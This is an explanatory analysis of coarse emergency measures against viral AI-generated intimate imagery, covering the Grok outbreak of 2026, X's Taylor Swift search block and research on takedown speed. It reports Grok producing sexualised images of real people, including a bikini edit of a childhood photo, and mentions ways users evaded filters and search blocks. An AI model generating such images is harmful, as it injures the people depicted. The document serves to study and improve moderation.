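# Emergency measures against viral AI-generated abuse: what they cost and how well they work

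## What an emergency measure is and where it can act

AI-generated abuse is the use of generative AI to make images, video or audio that harm the real people they depict. Its best-documented form is non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images, real or synthetic, that are made or shared without the consent of the person shown. A synthetic image can be made from an ordinary photograph, such as a yearbook portrait, and "nudifying" a picture takes minutes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026). The victims are mostly women and girls. When the person shown is a child, the image is also child sexual abuse material.

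Some of the abuse degrades or deceives without any nudity. *Grok'd*, a report by the research group Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), classifies about 1,600 requests that X users sent to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, during one hour of 7 January 2026. Requests for images of women made up 72% of the total, and 98% of those asked for something sexual. Of the requests for images of men, 66% were sexual, and many sought to ridicule the man by making him fat, turning him into a baby or dressing him as a terrorist. CIR gathered the requests by keyword, so the percentages describe only the kinds of abuse it searched for, not all requests to Grok.

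In December 2017, before the current tools existed, Reddit users were already swapping celebrities' faces into nude pictures. The problem has since spread far beyond celebrities, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which covers 41 days and 3,661 threads on an anonymous forum where some users post requests and others fulfil them.

An outbreak is viral when new copies or new requests appear faster than moderators can deal with them. Either a file or a practice can spread this way. The attacker's video of the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019, which was real rather than AI-generated, spread as a file. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen, then a Facebook vice-president, attributed its spread to coordinated uploaders, news outlets that broadcast it and ordinary people who shared it, some of them to denounce it. The requests that CIR collected are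 an example of a spreading practice. More than half reused the same or similar wording, as people copied the method and produced a new picture each time. Removing copies helps against a spreading file but does little against a spreading practice, because the next image has no earlier copy to match.

In this situation companies and governments turn to coarse measures, which are emergency restrictions on a whole name, feature, group of users or country, imposed because nobody can yet tell abusive use from legitimate use quickly enough. An emergency should end, so a well-made measure has an exit criterion, a condition set in advance under which whoever imposed the measure will lift it.

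### The chain from request to harm

Ding and colleagues sort the technology behind synthetic NCII into eleven kinds, from training datasets to payment processors, but a shorter list is enough for emergency purposes.

Viral AI-generated abuse begins when someone asks a generator for an abusive image and gets one. Harm can start before anyone else sees the image, because its maker can threaten to release it. Once the maker posts it, recommendation feeds and search engines spread it to people who don't follow the account. In a test that Ding and colleagues cite, the researcher Genevieve Oh ran about 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures. When a search paired the name with a word for synthetic imagery, an abusive site appeared on the first page 99.69% of the time. Viewers reshare the image, and copies end up on other services, beyond the control of the company that first hosted it. Many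 victims withdraw from online life for fear of more abuse.

Grok on X combined the first two links, because the chatbot posted its images directly in public replies. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Oh counted roughly 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour over one day, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading sites for sexualised deepfakes. The 79 covers only undressing images, a slightly narrower category, but no choice of definition is likely to close a gap that large.

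### Which measure acts on which link

| Link in the chain | Coarse measures | What they do not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Generating | Paywall, rate limit, name block in the generator, feature shutdown | Images that already exist; other generators |
| Posting | Rate limit on posts or uploads | Private messages; other services |
| Recommendation and search | Name block in search | The posts themselves; anyone with a direct link |
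| Resharing | Rate limit on forwarding | Downloads and screenshots |
| Copies elsewhere | None that the first service can apply alone | |
| Access to the whole service | Geoblock, removal from app stores | Users in other countries; people who already have the app |

A name block rejects any search or generation request that contains a given person's name. X's block on Taylor Swift's name in January 2024 applied only to searches (Reuters, *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*, 2024). A feature shutdown turns off a product function for everyone. In July 2026, Meta shut down a function that let users generate images from public Instagram accounts, three days after launching it (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). A rate limit caps how often an account may generate, post, forward or view something in a given time, so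 it slows abuse without forbidding anything outright.

A geoblock applies only to users who appear to be in certain countries. Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, barred access to all of Grok on 11 January 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *MCMC bars access to Elon Musk’s Grok over explicit images* (2026) reported that the bar would stay until effective safeguards were in place. The regulator lifted it on 23 January after X confirmed that it had installed them, according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). The safeguards requirement was a loose exit criterion, because X could meet it by its own confirmation. Fairplay's *Open Letter Signed by Coalition of 28 Organizations* (2026) requested a broader measure, asking Apple and Google to drop both Grok and X from their app stores. That would have shut out newcomers to X who had no interest in generating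 images.

A measure aimed at the right link can still fail if it covers only part of it. One model can be available through several interfaces. When X put Grok's image generation behind a paywall, non-subscribers could still use Grok's separate app and website, according to STV News' *Musk claims outcry over Grok deepfakes is an 'excuse for censorship'*. Some generators also cannot be turned off centrally. In the University of Surrey's *Grok image shutdown shows why AI innovation cannot outpace responsibility* (2026), the computer scientist Nishanth Sastry distinguishes hosted systems, which their owner can restrict centrally or by region, from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and which are much harder to control after release.

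### Why companies reach for a switch

A company can turn off a function that it hosts within minutes. The precise alternatives take longer, and for different reasons.

A classifier, a program that sorts content into allowed and forbidden, learns from labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says a classifier needs thousands of them, and retraining whenever the policy changes. Rosen similarly said Facebook failed to detect the Christchurch video automatically because it had too few examples of similar content. Human review starts only after somebody notices the content. The first user report of that video reached Facebook 29 minutes after the broadcast began and 12 minutes after it ended.

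Hash matching compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with a list of fingerprints of known abusive files. Somebody has to find the first copy, and altered copies can go undetected. In the first 24 hours after the Christchurch attack, Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies of the attack video at upload and removed about 300,000 more after they had been posted, roughly one in five of those it caught. It found more than 800 visually distinct variants. Legal deadlines are slower than any of these tools. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. At the hourly rate Oh measured, Grok would have produced more than 300,000 new ones in that time.

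The gap between crude and precise tools is narrowing. OpenAI's newer safety models read a written policy directly, so a company can change the rule without retraining the model. They need more time and computing power than a traditional classifier, and OpenAI concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform them. CIR argues that X didn't need a sophisticated tool in the Grok case, because the wording was so repetitive that X could have blocked the common phrases with little effect on other users. That is plausible for the first wave, but a phrase filter would have needed constant attention. Two days after collecting the requests, CIR's analysts took only 15 minutes to find two workarounds already in use. The need for speed justifies a coarse measure for hours or days, but that justification weakens the longer the measure stays in place.

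### Four questions for every measure

An emergency measure can be judged by how much abuse it stops, how much legitimate use it stops, whether it draws attention to the material, and where the abuse goes instead.

The usual measure of abuse is prevalence, the share of all content, or of all views, that is abusive. Facebook (2019) adopted it because, unlike a count of removals, it includes material that nobody detected or reported. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook at 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10–0.11% two quarters earlier. Such a figure is of little use in an outbreak against one person, because thousands of images of one woman can do her lasting harm without changing a platform-wide percentage. A company would learn more from a narrower measure, such as the share of search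 results for her name that are abusive.

Evasion means getting the same result on the same service despite a restriction, and it makes the measure less effective. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that during X's block on searches for Swift, users could still find posts by making a trivial change to how they typed her name.

Overblocking is stopping legitimate searches, posts or requests along with the abusive ones. A fan who looked up Swift's tour dates on X that weekend got an error message. Moderators who judge items one at a time also make mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one removal in ten on Facebook and Instagram was wrong. A coarse measure has no such error rate because nobody examines individual cases. The harm it does is the loss of every legitimate use of the blocked name or function, except where people can do the same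 thing another way.

Attention backfire, often called the Streisand effect, is a rise in interest in material caused by an attempt to hide it. The singer Barbra Streisand sued over a photograph of her home, and *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015) concludes that few people would have known of the picture if she had left it alone. In an outbreak, it is hard to tell whether interest rose because a company blocked the material or because of news reports, which appear whether or not anything is blocked. Rosen, for example, thought that news reports of the Christchurch video may have led people to look for it.

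Displacement is the movement of abusive activity to another service after a restriction. Ding and colleagues recount that in April 2025 a site that hosts image models banned models of real people, and users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to a competitor. Abusers have many alternatives. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, identified nearly 200 "nudifying" programs. The number of re-uploads alone doesn't show what share of the models moved. Ding and colleagues also cite a count of almost 35,000 models of real people across hosting sites. The two counts come from different investigations, but together they suggest that a good part of the models were not re-uploaded to that competitor.

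### Responsible pause or late substitute

People who agree about the harm still disagree about blunt measures. Some treat a pause as the responsible default. The MCMC called its block preventive and proportionate, and three US senators wanted Grok and X removed from the app stores until Musk had addressed their concerns. The argument for a pause is that users can make up for a lost week of image generation, but a victim can't take back an image once it has spread.

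Others see the pause as a substitute for safeguards that the company owed at launch. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America made this case to regulators in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026). He blamed "foreseeable and purposeful choices" at xAI and noted that a coalition had asked for an investigation the previous August. The law professor Clare McGlynn, in The American Bazaar, accused X of withdrawing access for most users instead of making sure that Grok could not produce abuse. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, conceded that the paywall might slightly reduce the volume of abuse and make offenders easier to trace, but still called it "the monetisation of abuse". Musk dismissed the outcry as an excuse for censorship.

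Some of this disagreement is less deep than it sounds. The deepfake researcher Henry Ajder, whom Nolan interviewed, called the paywall "a blunt instrument", but the objection was that it stopped too little, because anyone with a month's subscription could go on making the same images. The MCMC had a similar complaint. It blocked Grok because X's replies to its notices relied mainly on users reporting abuse.

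CIR thinks ordinary safeguards would have gone a long way toward preventing the emergency, and notes that rival generators with basic filters have suffered far less visible abuse. Part of that difference may come from where the output appears. Ding and colleagues cite reporting that people also used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis, but those chatbots reply in private, while Grok replied in a public feed. The comparison supports filtering requests, and at least as strongly supports keeping a generator's output out of a public feed until the filters work.

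Whether a company was careless in launching a function is a separate question from whether it should shut it off now, and a company without finer controls has more reason to shut it off. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, said on 9 July that nothing short of a clear opt-in was acceptable for Meta's Instagram function, for example, and when Meta withdrew the function a day later, the union called the withdrawal "the responsible thing to do".

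## Deciding whether to act before the facts are complete

The first decision in an outbreak is whether to impose a coarse measure now or wait until a precise one is ready. Acting early may shut out legitimate users over a false alarm, while waiting lets more people see the material. Whoever decides must judge how likely the alarm is to be correct and how much harm can still be prevented.

### Signals that justify alarm

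A jump in volume above the usual level is the easiest signal to automate, but it can be badly misleading. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual abuse material. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and contained nothing that investigators could act on. The head of the CyberTipline called Amazon's volume "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026).

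Observers misread the surge in Amazon's reports twice. The reports came from scanning public web data before Amazon trained its models on it. A researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society recalls that early accounts didn't explain what the number of reports meant, so readers could assume that it counted AI-generated images. The researcher then understood every report to be a match with a known image of a real victim, but after human review Amazon concluded that 99.60% were false positives and retracted them, which left 4,376.

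A trained reviewer checking a hundred of those reports at random would probably have found no genuine image. Before trusting a jump in reports, a company should check whether one source accounts for most of it and review a small random sample. Even without Amazon's reports, the number of AI-linked reports rose to more than 400,000 in 2025, about six times the 2024 total. These are tips rather than separate victims or images, and many don't establish that AI played any part, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026).

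Repeated, near-identical requests, as in the Grok case, show that people are copying a method. A keyword search like the one CIR ran can exaggerate the repetition, because it favours posts that share words. Harmless fads also spread through copied wording, so someone has to look at what the requests produce. The number of people making the requests also matters. CIR found that prolific posters accounted for a substantial part of the abuse. If a few accounts send most of the requests, suspending them may be enough, without any coarse measure. A rule aimed only at new accounts would have missed many of the prolific posters, since only six of the twenty most active had joined in 2025.

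Reports from the people depicted are harder to dismiss, because the person in a picture usually knows whether she posed for it or agreed to its release. Hundreds of British under-18s who reported nude or sexual imagery of themselves have said that it was faked or manipulated, according to *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*, from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to get such imagery taken down. A child may be wrong about whether a picture is fake, but the report isn't a false alarm, because the picture is abusive either way. The bigger problem is that many victims don't know the images exist, so a lack of reports is poor evidence of how much abuse there is. Someone can also file a false report to get an unwelcome but lawful picture removed.

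An image that appears to show a child can justify action even if the number of such images isn't rising. Reviewers can misjudge age in both directions, since some adults look young and a generated body has no actual age. When the decision concerns a generator, testing it directly can be more informative than counting images of uncertain age. A member of CIR's staff submitted a childhood photograph of themselves to Grok's website, which required no login, and received a version in a bikini. This result showed that the safeguard had failed, regardless of the ages of the people in other users' images.

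### Comparing harm and cost

Two products give a rough comparison:

*harm avoided = exposures still to come × share the measure stops × harm per exposure*

*cost = legitimate uses lost per hour × hours in force × value of each use*

An emergency measure is worth imposing if it prevents more harm than it causes. Nobody can put a defensible figure on the harm of one abusive view or one failed search, but the comparison requires only the ratio between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a set of abusive posts will collect another million views and that blocking a name in search would prevent half of them. The block would also refuse 20,000 legitimate searches an hour for 48 hours, or 960,000 in all. It would be justified if one abusive view does more than about twice as much harm as one failed search, and most people would put the ratio far higher.

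The same calculation can account for doubt about the alarm, because a measure prevents no harm if the outbreak isn't real. If the company thinks one view is twenty times as bad as one failed search, it should act even if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the outbreak is real. If it expects to keep the block for two weeks without preventing any more views, it needs to be about two-thirds sure. Weak evidence can therefore justify a short block but not a long one.

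The share that a measure stops is usually the least reliable number. Analysts often estimate it by deleting the offenders' activity from old data and counting what is left. Verdolotti, Nogara and colleagues (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, tested this method in a simulated social network calibrated on Italian Twitter posts about Covid vaccines. They banned the five accounts that spread the most low-quality content and compared the result with the estimate from deleting those accounts' posts afterwards. After the ban, the remaining users reshared other low-quality material, which erased 21% of the predicted benefit under one method of choosing the accounts and 12% under another. These percentages may not apply to intimate images, but the deletion method probably overstates the benefit there too, since people who want such material can look for another copy.

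On the cost side, a raw count of refused requests tends to overstate the loss, because some users find what they wanted another way.

### What the comparison leaves out

Harm to the person depicted is not proportional to views. A fake nude seen by forty classmates can do more damage than one that forty thousand strangers scroll past, but the formula gives the first case almost no weight. It also omits the harm of a threat to release the image, which needs no views at all. Later sharing adds to the harm, and NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes the victim as re-traumatised every time the material is shared online. When deciding whether to restrict a generator, the number of new people depicted per hour is a better measure of harm than views.

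The comparison doesn't apply to child sexual abuse material, which is illegal and which US companies must report to the CyberTipline when they suspect it. It is unacceptable to leave such an image up or let a generator keep producing more, however much legitimate use is lost by stopping it. If blocking one kind of request would reliably stop the output, the whole service doesn't have to be shut down, and the formula can still help to choose between measures that respect this limit.

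### How quickly the chance to prevent harm disappears

The number of views still to come falls with every hour of delay. If a post has a half-life of 6 hours, meaning it collects half of its eventual views in that time, the share still to come after *t* hours is 2^(−t/6). That is about 89% after 1 hour, 14% after 17 hours and 0.4% after 48 hours, the time US law allows for removing a reported intimate image.

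Real half-lives vary widely between services. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan, 2023) tracked the views of about 5,000 tweets and found that the median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its 24-hour view count. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026), a consultant's compilation, covers more services but counts engagement (likes, shares and comments) instead of views. *Measurement and Metrics for Content Moderation* (Edelson, Kovba and colleagues, 2025) followed 2.6 million Facebook posts by news and entertainment pages. The median post took three hours to collect half of its engagement, according to Northeastern University's *Facebook's content moderation 'happens too late,' says new Northeastern research* (2025).

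The table applies the same formula to each half-life.

| Service and source | Half-life | Still to come after 1 hour | After 17 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, engagement (Graffius) | 52 minutes | 45% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Twitter, views (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 79.5 minutes | 59% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Facebook pages, engagement (Edelson and colleagues) | 3 hours | 79% | 2% | under 0.01% |
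| Worked example | 6 hours | 89% | 14% | 0.4% |
| Instagram, engagement (Graffius) | 18.3 hours | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| YouTube, engagement (Graffius) | 10.6 days | 99.7% | 95% | 88% |

Taking an hour to check an alarm before acting reduces what an emergency measure can prevent by almost nothing on YouTube, but by more than half on X. X should therefore act first and check the alarm while the measure is in force.

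A block becomes less useful as interest fades. In the invented name block example, assume that interest has a 6-hour half-life and fades at the same rate with or without the block. The block then stops 40,000 searches to prevent about 103,000 views in its first two hours, but stops another 40,000 to prevent about 500 views in its last two hours, at the end of the second day.

A half-life is a fair guide to the first hours, but these late figures are too low because attention doesn't decay at a constant rate. In Edelson's data, posts received 16.5% of their engagement after the first 48 hours, while the formula with a three-hour half-life predicts almost none. Part of the gap arises because some posts keep attracting engagement for much longer than the median post. Pfeffer and colleagues found a similar split on Twitter, where many posts soon stopped gaining views while others kept gaining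 them along a slow logarithmic curve. For about one tweet in twenty, views grew by more than half between the first and third day.

### Why reposts restart the clock

The calculation so far covers a single post. Suppose the original will collect 100,000 views, with a half-life of 6 hours. After 17 hours, about 14,000 are still to come. But if somebody uploaded a copy an hour ago that will be equally popular, about 89,000 of its views are also still to come. That makes 103,000 remaining views, more than when the original first went up, and removing only the original would stop about 14% of them.

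Removing a post usually removes its ordinary reshares too, but a fresh upload has to be found separately. When users are copying a method, each new picture draws its own viewers from the time it is posted, and future views will include those of pictures that nobody has made yet. It can therefore be worth stopping an outbreak on its third day even if every picture from the first day has lost its audience.

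### What the research on removal speed found

Two modelling papers reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) concluded in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* that removal within 24 hours can reduce harm even on a service as fast as Twitter. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* that platforms mostly remove content too late.

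Schneider and Rizoiu modelled how posts trigger further posts in two Twitter topics from the second half of 2022, using 479,051 posts tagged #climatescam and 278,899 with "America first" hashtags. They treated each topic as a self-exciting process, in which every post temporarily raises the rate of new ones. Their central quantity, *n\**, is the number of harmful posts that one harmful post directly triggers, similar to the reproduction number of a disease. The median *n\** was 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for "America first". Half of the direct responses appeared within about 7 minutes for #climatescam and about 14 minutes for "America first".

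Removal after a day still reduces the spread despite these short half-lives, because their model has a long tail. Their equations imply that about 14% of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam post come after 24 hours, and those responses would provoke others. A post with *n\** = 0.75 leads to a cascade of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 posts, counting itself. If the platform removes every harmful post 24 hours after it appears, *n\** falls to about 0.65 and the cascade to about 2.8 posts, a reduction of 29%. For the "America first" topic, the reduction was 13%. Late removal achieves more when content is more viral, because each prevented response would have had more descendants.

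Truong and colleagues first estimated how long platforms take to remove illegal content. They used about half a million removals from 2024, recorded in the public database where the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to log their moderation decisions. The average time from posting to removal was an estimated 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube, where most of the cases concerned copyright. For non-consensual intimate images on TikTok, the average was also 6 days.

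Researchers simulated about 10,000 accounts that posted and reshared messages, with and without removal of illegal content. Removal after an average of less than nine hours cut illegal content, and the number of times users saw it, by 95–100%. With an average delay of one day, views fell by only about 60%. Beyond 46 days, removal made no noticeable difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

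Much of the disagreement comes from the different delays the teams considered. Schneider and Rizoiu studied a 24-hour limit, while Truong and colleagues found real delays of weeks or months. At one day both models show a benefit, and it is larger in Truong and colleagues' paper, despite the more pessimistic title. Differences in method contribute to this gap. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, nothing comes down before the 24 hours are up, and each harmful response then stays up for its own 24 hours. Truong and colleagues used random removal times that average one day, so nearly a third of the posts disappear within nine hours, and each removal deletes the message from every feed at once. Schneider and Rizoiu also counted harmful posts, while Truong and colleagues counted views.

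Measurements on Facebook are closer to the lower estimates. In *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023) tracked posts by 2,551 US news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 2021. In the weeks before the riot, the median removed post had been up for 21 hours, and removing it prevented about 21% of its predicted engagement. Six days after the riot, Facebook began removing older posts, and removals made more than 30 hours after posting prevented only 0.6%. Edelson and colleagues later estimated that removals in the summer of 2023 prevented 24–30% of engagement overall. Both studies cover public pages rather than intimate images, and most of the posts removed in 2023 were spam, so the studies are better evidence about timing than about this kind of abuse.

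There is also reason to doubt the nine-hour threshold. Verdolotti and colleagues used a version of the same simulator in which the typical first reshare came 4.9 hours after the post, compared with about six minutes in the real data. If Truong's version has a similar lag, it makes removal within a few hours look more effective than it would be. The finding that removal helps within hours but is useless after weeks doesn't depend on the exact threshold.

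Newer data show that some takedowns can take much longer even when the typical response is quick. On the social network Bluesky, the median delay for 213,677 takedowns was 8.5 hours, but one in twenty took about two weeks or longer, according to *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026). Self-reported speed can be worthless. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) documents that X's entries in the EU database show a delay of exactly zero, and Truong and colleagues left X out because its data looked suspicious.

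A company short of time should first review the posts that are spreading fastest. Of the 3,843 posts removed before the riot in Goldstein's data, 61 viral ones had collected 45% of the engagement, and Facebook had taken longer to remove them than the rest. Truong and colleagues concluded that much of the delay comes before anyone has flagged the content, because platforms report that they usually act within a day of a notification. Earlier detection would therefore save more time than faster review.

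In doubtful cases, Truong and colleagues suggest showing a post to fewer people until reviewers decide, rather than removing it or leaving it fully visible. If the alarm proves false, the company can restore the post's visibility, and its author will have lost some reach but kept the post.

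## Blocking a person's name in search and in generators

A name block is one of the quickest coarse measures because a company needs only the victim's name to start. It leaves every post up but closes one route to them, which is useful while moderators don't yet know where all the copies are. Ben Decker of the threat intelligence group Memetica said in an Associated Press (AP) story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer that limiting search is "the simplest thing you can do" in that situation.

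### How a name block matches requests

In search, a name block compares each query with a list of blocked names before the service looks for results. If the query matches, the user gets an error message or an empty page. The simplest version stops only queries identical to a listed name. A more thorough version ignores capitals, spaces and punctuation. The broadest versions look for the first name and surname anywhere in the query, and also catch nicknames, misspellings and spellings in other alphabets.

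Broader matching is harder to evade but blocks more legitimate queries. A rule against any query containing both "Taylor" and "Swift" would also block a search for a programmer named Taylor who uses Apple's Swift language.

The company also has to choose where the rule applies, because blocking a name in one part of the service doesn't block it in the others. Search results are often split into tabs for posts, people, images and lists. The service may also suggest names as users type, or display them as trending topics.

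### X and Taylor Swift, January 2024

Decker traced the Swift images to a campaign to produce sexual AI images of famous women, which began on fringe platforms in 2023. At least one of the Swift images was online by 6 January, and they went viral on X on 24 January. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, found at least a couple of dozen different images. The most widely shared had a football theme, and some showed violence against Swift.

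Reports of the audience size vary. NBC New York's *AI-generated nude images of Taylor Swift went viral on X* reports more than 27 million views and 260,000 likes in 19 hours, after which X suspended the account responsible. The Verge's *Trolls have flooded X with graphic Taylor Swift AI fakes* (2024) reports that one post drew more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts in about 17 hours. Rappler later reported 47 million views for one image. Journalists probably checked the view counts at different times or looked at different posts. All three figures count views, and one person can view a post several times.

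X's trending topics and search helped the images spread. "Taylor Swift AI" trended in some regions, and searching for the phrase brought up the images, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*.

On Friday X said it was removing the images and acting against the accounts that had posted them. CNN reported that by Saturday 27 January, searching for Swift's name on X produced an error message. X called the block "a temporary action" taken "with an abundance of caution", and named no condition for lifting it.

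X's block on searches for Taylor Swift had large gaps. Value The Markets' *X pauses Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images spread* reports that her plain name produced an error, as did her name typed as one word or followed by "AI". But adding punctuation or a search operator brought back normal results. In a test described in CBS News' *X blocks searches for "Taylor Swift" after explicit deepfakes go viral*, putting an extra word in the middle of the name also worked, and some of the fakes were still circulating. This suggests that X had blocked a short list of specific queries rather than every query containing the name.

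CNN also found that searching for the plain name still brought up results under the "Media" and "List" tabs. The media tab was a strange gap to leave, since someone looking for pictures would go there first. CNN didn't report whether the abusive images appeared there.

X restored searches for Taylor Swift's name on the evening of Monday 29 January, after blocking them for a little over two days. On Tuesday it still seemed to be blocking the phrase "Taylor Swift AI", according to AP's *X restores Taylor Swift searches after deepfake explicit images triggered temporary block* (2024). X had in effect narrowed the block from her name to the phrase most closely tied to the images. It could have started with the narrower block on Thursday, when the phrase was already trending.

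No public measurement shows how many views the block prevented. It can't have prevented any of the 45 million views of the most popular post, which X had removed about two days earlier. At most, it reduced the views that reposts and newer fakes got through search. To estimate that reduction, X would have had to compare how many views of abusive posts came from search before and during the block. A fall in total views over the weekend would be weak evidence that the block worked, because moderators were also removing posts, fans were flooding the relevant hashtags with other pictures of Swift, and interest was fading.

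### How many ordinary searches the block breaks

Platforms don't publish what share of searches for a victim's name are attempts to find the abusive images, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose people search for a famous woman's name 1,000,000 times a day, 3% of those searches are for the images, and 40% of the people making them get around the block. The block then stops 18,000 of the 30,000 abusive searches. It also blocks 970,000 legitimate searches, or about 54 for every abusive one it stops.

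If *p* is the share of searches that are abusive and *e* is the share of those that evade the block, the ratio is:

*legitimate searches broken per abusive search stopped = (1 − p) / (p × (1 − e))*

The ratio depends much more on *p* than on *e*. If nobody had evaded X's block, the ratio in the example would improve only from 54 to 32. If the abusive share rose from 3% to 30%, with evasion still at 40%, it would fall to about 4. A company with limited time to work on a name block should therefore find out what people are searching for before it fixes the matching.

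The block may still be justified at a ratio of 54 to 1, because one successful abusive search may well do more than 54 times as much harm as one failed ordinary search. The example also leaves out two things that favor the block. Ordinary users can evade it too, and if 40% of them do, it breaks only 582,000 legitimate searches. More importantly, people who search for a singer during an outbreak may see the images without wanting to. If 5% of ordinary searchers would have come across one by accident, the block spares 48,500 people from seeing it, far more than the number of deliberate searches it stops.

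When the victim isn't famous, a block can stop more abusive searches than legitimate ones. Suppose people search for her name 500 times a day during the outbreak and 80% of them want the images. If 40% of those people again evade the block, it stops 240 abusive searches and breaks 100 legitimate ones. But if she shares her name with other people, who attract another 4,500 searches a day between them, most of the legitimate searches it breaks are for them.

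A narrower rule would block the name only when it appears with a sexual term. We assume that 70% of the abusive searches for the famous woman include such a term, as do 0.1% of the legitimate ones, such as some searches for news about the incident.

| Invented case | Abusive searches stopped per day | Legitimate searches broken per day | Legitimate broken per abusive stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous victim, name alone | 18,000 | 970,000 | 54 |
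| Famous victim, name plus sexual terms | 12,600 | 970 | 0.08 |
| Little-known victim, rare name | 240 | 100 | 0.4 |
| Little-known victim, shared name | 240 | 4,600 | 19 |

On these assumptions, the narrower rule keeps 70% of the benefit while blocking a thousandth as many legitimate searches. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because a user whose search fails can drop the sexual term and try again. Even if 80% of the abusive searchers got round the rule, it would still stop more than four abusive searches for each legitimate one it blocked. The rule depends on the platform keeping the images out of the results for the plain name. X may not have been able to do that during the Swift outbreak, when new fakes were arriving faster than it removed them. Blocking the whole name for a day or two is easier to defend in that situation than when the ordinary results are clean.

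The choice of extra terms matters too. Once the story is in the news, many people will type the victim's name with "AI", which isn't a sexual term, to read about what happened.

### What users do when a term stops working

The 40% evasion rate is a guess, and the closest research concerns hashtags about eating disorders. In 2012 Instagram began blocking searches for some tags that promoted anorexia and similar conditions, and showing warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 and found that users had created an average of about 40 new spellings for each of 17 restricted tags. Posts under the new spellings received 15–30% more likes and comments than posts under the originals. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicide more often, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

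The full headline of Georgia Tech's article adds that banning words "makes it worse", but these figures can't establish that. People who learn a disguised tag are likely to be the most committed members, and they might have posted darker material and liked more of each other's posts even without a ban. The researchers had no similar community on an unrestricted Instagram to compare them with. There is much stronger evidence that new spellings spread. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) analysed more than two million Instagram posts in a follow-up, *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, and found that spelling variation became more frequent over time, so a fixed list of blocked terms would have caught less and less.

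Much of the material had no hashtag to block. In *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) looked for such posts without searching for hashtags. Instagram restricted hashtag searches for terms such as "thinspiration" but let users search for accounts with the same words in their names or profiles. Gerrard found 96 accounts this way, 74 of them public, and coded 1,612 of their posts. Another 1,000 posts came from 50 Tumblr blogs that Tumblr had recommended. Only 779 of the 2,612 posts (30%) carried any hashtag, so a hashtag block could not have caught the rest. The percentage could be different among accounts found by another method.

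Recommendations were another route to content about eating disorders. After Gerrard browsed and saved some posts, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest all began to suggest such content, even though Gerrard hadn't posted, followed anyone or liked anything. Pinterest emailed these suggestions almost daily. Gerrard concluded that hashtag blocks don't work on people who already belong to these networks and seem designed to protect newcomers instead.

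The people on the message boards where the Swift images began didn't need X's search to find them. Blocking her name could only affect the much larger group who had heard about the images and were curious, or who ran into them while looking for something else. Most of these people don't know any coded spellings, and an outbreak lasts days, while the eating disorder communities in the Instagram research had years to develop theirs. Coded spellings should therefore be rarer at first than that research suggests, and become more common if the block stays. On X, nobody needed them because ordinary punctuation was enough to get around the block.

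Georgia Tech's researchers suggested leaving the terms searchable but putting links to help organisations at the top of the page and offering recovery-related terms in the search box. An equivalent for a victim's name would be a results page that shows her own account and established news outlets and holds back images that nobody has reviewed. Most of the 970,000 ordinary searches in the example would still return something useful. This page takes longer to build than an error message, so a company would need to build it in advance.

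### Name blocks inside generators

A user can specify a face in a generator by naming the person, describing them or uploading a photograph. A name block would have stopped few of the requests to Grok that began with a photograph of a woman who wasn't famous, because those requests didn't need to include a name.

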